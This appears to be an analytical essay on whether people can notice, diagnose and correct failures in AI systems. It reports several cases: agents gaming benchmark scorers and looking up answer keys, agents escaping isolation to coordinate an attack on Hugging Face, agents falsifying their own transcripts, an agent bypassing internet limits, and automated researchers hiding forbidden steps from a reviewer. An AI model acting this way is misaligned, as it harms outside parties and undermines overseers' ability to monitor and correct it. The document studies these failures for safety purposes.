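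## Checking systems that outperform their checkers

The engineers who audited SWE-bench could read a test and see why it was unfair, and they could take their time because a few more months of misleading scores did little harm. Correcting a capable AI system can be harder. Someone has to notice the failure, find its cause, fix it, and do all this before the harm is serious. Correction fails if any of these four requirements is not met. If a team met each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would correct only about two-thirds of failures (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

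### Noticing a failure

Researchers can use simulated robots to test how well people notice failures, because the simulator records forces and speeds while people see only a video. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a small test of this kind. A language model wrote and revised the robots' rewards, and two of the paper's authors watched 257 clips of the trained robots without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated how fully each robot had completed its task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked.

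On simple manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer, the raters' judgments of task completion closely matched the benchmark score, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation fell to 0.36 for robot arms that assist a patient and to 0.26 for humanoid robots that walk or crawl.

The two low figures seem to have different explanations. On the assistive tasks, the raters probably missed failures. Their average score was 0.45, compared with the benchmark's 0.24. The camera was often too far away to show whether a tool was touching the patient, so an arm that reached the right place looked successful. On the humanoid tasks, the raters caught failures that the benchmark's score didn't reflect. Their average was 0.10, compared with the benchmark's 0.33. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward supplied with the benchmark,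 and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies, which hopped facing backwards or rocked in place, scored about as well.

One assistive robot scored well on the reference reward for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The robot didn't need to be more capable than the people watching for them to miss this, because force is very hard to judge from a video.

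These are rough figures from two raters who knew the tasks well. The 95 per cent interval for the assistive correlation is 0.00 to 0.76, which overlaps the interval for simple manipulation. The raters also agreed less about naturalness (0.54) than about completion (0.83). But on the humanoid tasks, 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, so other raters would probably have judged those nine policies the same way.

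A model can watch far more video than two people can, but Claude Opus 5 also had trouble rating completion. Its ratings of high-scoring policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human raters' average difference stayed near 0.23 at every level. Some of the model's disagreement may have been correct, since the humanoid robots' high scores were undeserved. But when the researchers looked at clips themselves, they found that the model had rated some in which the camera angle hid the outcome.

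Training can also make failures harder to notice. In 2024, Wen and co-authors found that training a language model on human approval made its wrong answers more convincing, much as one would expect from Wentworth's argument about hidden faults.

Developers can also check the reasoning that many models write out before they act. The survey *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes this text as useful for detecting gaming. But if developers build a monitor that reads the reasoning into the training reward, a model can learn to disguise its reasoning and keep gaming. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning is harder to monitor.

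### Whether exploits are becoming more complex

People noticed the CoastRunners exploit by watching a boat go round in circles. Rogero argues in his survey that exploits have since become much more sophisticated. He wrote it for MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, so he approaches the evidence from the pessimistic side of the debate.

His examples from 2026 do involve more steps than the boat's. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the answers online and decoded them. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times in the runs Anthropic documented. When Alibaba's language-model team, Qwen, blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get round the block. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. The reviewer judged that in 63 per cent of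 the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

This list has a selection bias because it includes only failures. Newer models also get longer tasks and more tools, which give them more opportunities for exploits. For example, a system can't look up an answer key online if it can't browse the web. The examples still show that the most complex known exploits are more complex than those of a few years ago, but not how many exploits went unnoticed.

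Rogero reports mixed results on whether more capable models game their tasks more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench also found more gaming in more capable models, except for Claude models, while SpecBench found less. These results count against the idea that greater capability always brings more gaming. But a model that games less often can still be harder to correct if each exploit takes investigators days to understand.

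### Finding the cause of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

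OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. Within hours they could produce the answers the benchmark asked for, but they wrongly believed that its automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained those answers in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and much less to steal answers.

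An agent can raise its score on an impossible task only by gaming the scorer. The faulty tasks in SWE-bench mostly just lowered scores, but those in ExploitGym gave hundreds of capable agents a shared reason to defeat the scorer. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

The investigation explains fairly well what the agents were trying to do. It doesn't explain why training had produced agents that would carry out an attack they recognised as unethical and outside their task. The investigators' remit excluded the earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's planned repairs. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for investigations that go further, to establish whether such behaviour comes from particular reinforcement-learning runs and whether a developer's planned countermeasures would deal with the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation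 could take weeks or months.

Investigators also need records they can trust. At least a fifth of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified passages, all small. When the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But people read the same transcripts, so a falsified one can mislead them too.

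### Repairs that do not last

OpenAI had already fixed part of the problem before the attack. According to Rogero's summary of a talk by two of its staff, models had exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages and later to gain control of it. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It withdrew the models' access, patched the weaknesses they had used and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

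The patch closed the known exploits but did not change whatever had made the models look for them. Rogero thinks training had reinforced the habit, because successful cheating raised scores. That is plausible, since Qwen3-4B learned to use its loophole the same way, but nobody has yet published the kind of investigation needed to confirm it.

An experiment with simulated regulations shows how patches can fail to keep up with the loopholes a model finds. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in 72 settings with written rules, such as airline fares and drug patents. The model earned reward for good outcomes under the rules, such as a cheap journey. Whenever it found a loophole, the researchers' program added a patch forbidding it, and training continued under the patched rules.

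They ran this cycle for 100 rounds in five settings, and new loopholes kept appearing until the end. Many patches addressed the visible form of an exploit but missed the mechanism behind it. In the drug-patent and credit-card settings, for example, the model kept the basic exploit and adapted it to the wording of the patches. Raising the penalties as much as twentyfold delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many of the known loopholes the model found.

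The patches may still have helped. The highest scores mostly came early, so later loopholes often earned less, and a regulator might accept many small loopholes in exchange for closing a few large ones. The study also relied on models to simulate the outcomes and to classify pairs of loopholes as the same or different, although human annotators usually agreed with the classifications.

Developers can also try to limit what a model learns from an exploit they haven't found. In "inoculation prompting", they tell the model during training that gaming is acceptable. A model that then games its task is following instructions, so training doesn't teach it to defy them. This doesn't change the proxy itself. Rogero describes inoculation prompting as one of the more successful methods, but says it has gaps and that researchers don't understand well why it works.

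### Correction after outside harm

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The repairs that followed, whatever their quality, came after the attack had harmed another company.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models. Reuters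 reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

An optimist can read these months as the correction loop working. People found the failure, let outsiders investigate it, stopped training at considerable cost, and caught a fault in a later model before its public release. This roughly matches Christiano's expectation that less capable systems will show recognisable signs of trouble first. The damage was also limited, and everyone who needed to learn from it still could.

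A pessimist can point out that developers missed two months of warning signs inside their own systems, and that their first repair lasted only days. The September incident came after the August pause, so whatever OpenAI changed in between was not enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last that people will get.

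Both readings fit the facts, and they differ mainly about the next failure. We can compare them by how long each failure lasted before anyone noticed. The misuse of the internal system went on for more than two months. OpenAI's discovery on 20 July came 12 days after the agents' first message on their board. The September incident was public within five days, so OpenAI must have noticed it sooner than that. The delays are getting shorter, but three cases from one company are too few to establish a trend, and they include only failures that someone eventually noticed. How much delay is acceptable also depends on what a system can do in that time. Once the agents had working credentials, they took less than a day and a half to get their own code running on Hugging Face's servers.

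The fourth need was not met in this incident, at least. People corrected the system after it had harmed outsiders, and they could correct it only because the harm was small enough to recover from.

### Models that correct other models

If people notice too little or act too slowly, models might do more of the correcting. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, offer the most encouraging evidence so far. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

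The scoring made it hard to succeed by improving on one benchmark alone. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks. A method that closes 0.9 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.1 on another has an arithmetic mean of 0.5 but a geometric mean of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. If it makes no progress on the second, it scores 0.

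The agents reduced all ten failures. For each one, their leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents could work on only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over. A varied set of checks therefore seems to matter a great deal, even when the corrector is capable.

The agents' best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. But each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after testing it, while the agents could revise theirs, and their result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' lead may reflect the value of revision as much as their ability.

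The researchers also found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. That reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots, and the real rate of cheating could be higher.

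Models can also do much of the work of designing rewards. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had a model watch videos of a trained robot, diagnose what was wrong and rewrite the reward. In one task, a humanoid had to push a package to a target. It soon succeeded every time, but by leaning on the package with its torso. The model noticed this and changed the reward so that pushing earned nothing unless both hands were touching the package. The robot's alignment score, which measures how well its behaviour followed the instruction, rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the later rounds. The benchmark's hand-written reward led to a score of 0.08.

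*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced a version of this method, called ERA-U, that ranks rewards only by a model's judgement of the robot's behaviour. ERA-U does not use the benchmark score during its search, but it still came second overall on 21 tasks and outranked most of the methods that used the benchmark's own signals. At least on those tasks, a model's judgement can therefore guide a search for better rewards about as well as a score written by people. However, the comparison itself used the benchmark score, and no method consistently produced behaviour that was both successful and natural on the assistive and humanoid tasks.

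Automated research systems may also use test results to choose which experiment to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems that write whole research papers. They gave each system five candidate experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. A careful researcher would choose without looking at the test data, which should serve only for a final check. The AI Scientist v2 picked that candidate in 49 per cent of 200 trials, but never when the scores were in their normal order. Agent Laboratory picked it 10 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent.

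Readers of the finished paper would see only the experiment that scored well. This is the survivorship problem again, now built into the program that does the research. Luo and colleagues asked a model to detect this and three other faults. It was right 51 per cent of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74 per cent when it also had the code and the logs. With the code and logs, it caught 78 per cent of the flawed projects but also flagged 30 per cent of the sound ones. If one project in ten were flawed, more than three-quarters of its warnings would be false alarms. The study used systems from 2025, and newer models may do better, but they would still need the logs.

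### Who supplies the standard?

A model that corrects another model needs a standard for what counts as better. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people chose the ten failures and validated the benchmarks before any agent started work. People also helped shape ERA-U, even though it is never given the benchmark score. Its designers compared 24 versions of the method by success on four benchmark tasks. ERA-U kept its rank when they left those tasks out of the comparison, so choosing a version this way probably didn't distort the result, but the standard still came from outside the model.

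Lee and colleagues left more of this work to models. The instruction was to stand behind the package, keep in contact and push, with no mention of hands. The model added the hands when it divided the task into steps. A second model, GPT-4.1, then scored alignment from videos. Most people would probably agree that a robot should push a package with its hands, but the rise from 0.30 to 0.68 shows only that one model's output led to higher scores from another. As with retrained reward models, the gap between the evaluator and the true goal remains.

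A model may also judge its own work poorly. When Liu and colleagues asked their trained model whether the loopholes it had found were exploitative, it flagged only 37 per cent of them on average. It recognised loopholes that used openly legal or ethical language well, but often missed those that depended on an ambiguous procedure or an interaction between two rules.

Who supplies the standard matters less where there is an easy and reliable check. A proof assistant is a program that can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, and barring bugs, it rejects an invalid proof however capable the author is. People still have to make sure that the formal statement of the theorem matches what they meant, but that is usually far easier than proving it. Some code is also easy to check. For a program that sorts a list, it is enough to confirm that the output is in order and contains the same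 items as the input. In such cases Christiano's claim that checking is easier than producing is plainly true, and models can do much of the correcting.

Most code has no such check, as the weak tests in SWE-bench Pro showed. Rogero cites the Qwen team's finding that gaming becomes more common as coding agents outgrow the programs that verify their work. He expects that checking code may become a tighter bottleneck than writing it.

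Nobody has a reliable way to check advice, policing or the safety of a future AI system, however much effort they put in. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because public benchmarks already existed for them. They contrast these failures with harder problems, such as supervising a system on work that people can't judge. They cite an argument that automated researchers could be dangerous on such problems, because people with flawed judgement would miss the errors. Their good results therefore don't carry over to the cases that worry Wentworth most.

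Better measurements can move a task from one group to the other. A force reading and a limit would make the robot that hurt its patient easy to catch, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving model judges quantities that a video doesn't show. The reference reward for the assistive tasks already included terms for contact force, but the robot still scored well on it. The researchers recognised the danger by comparing the force with an international specification for robots that work beside people.
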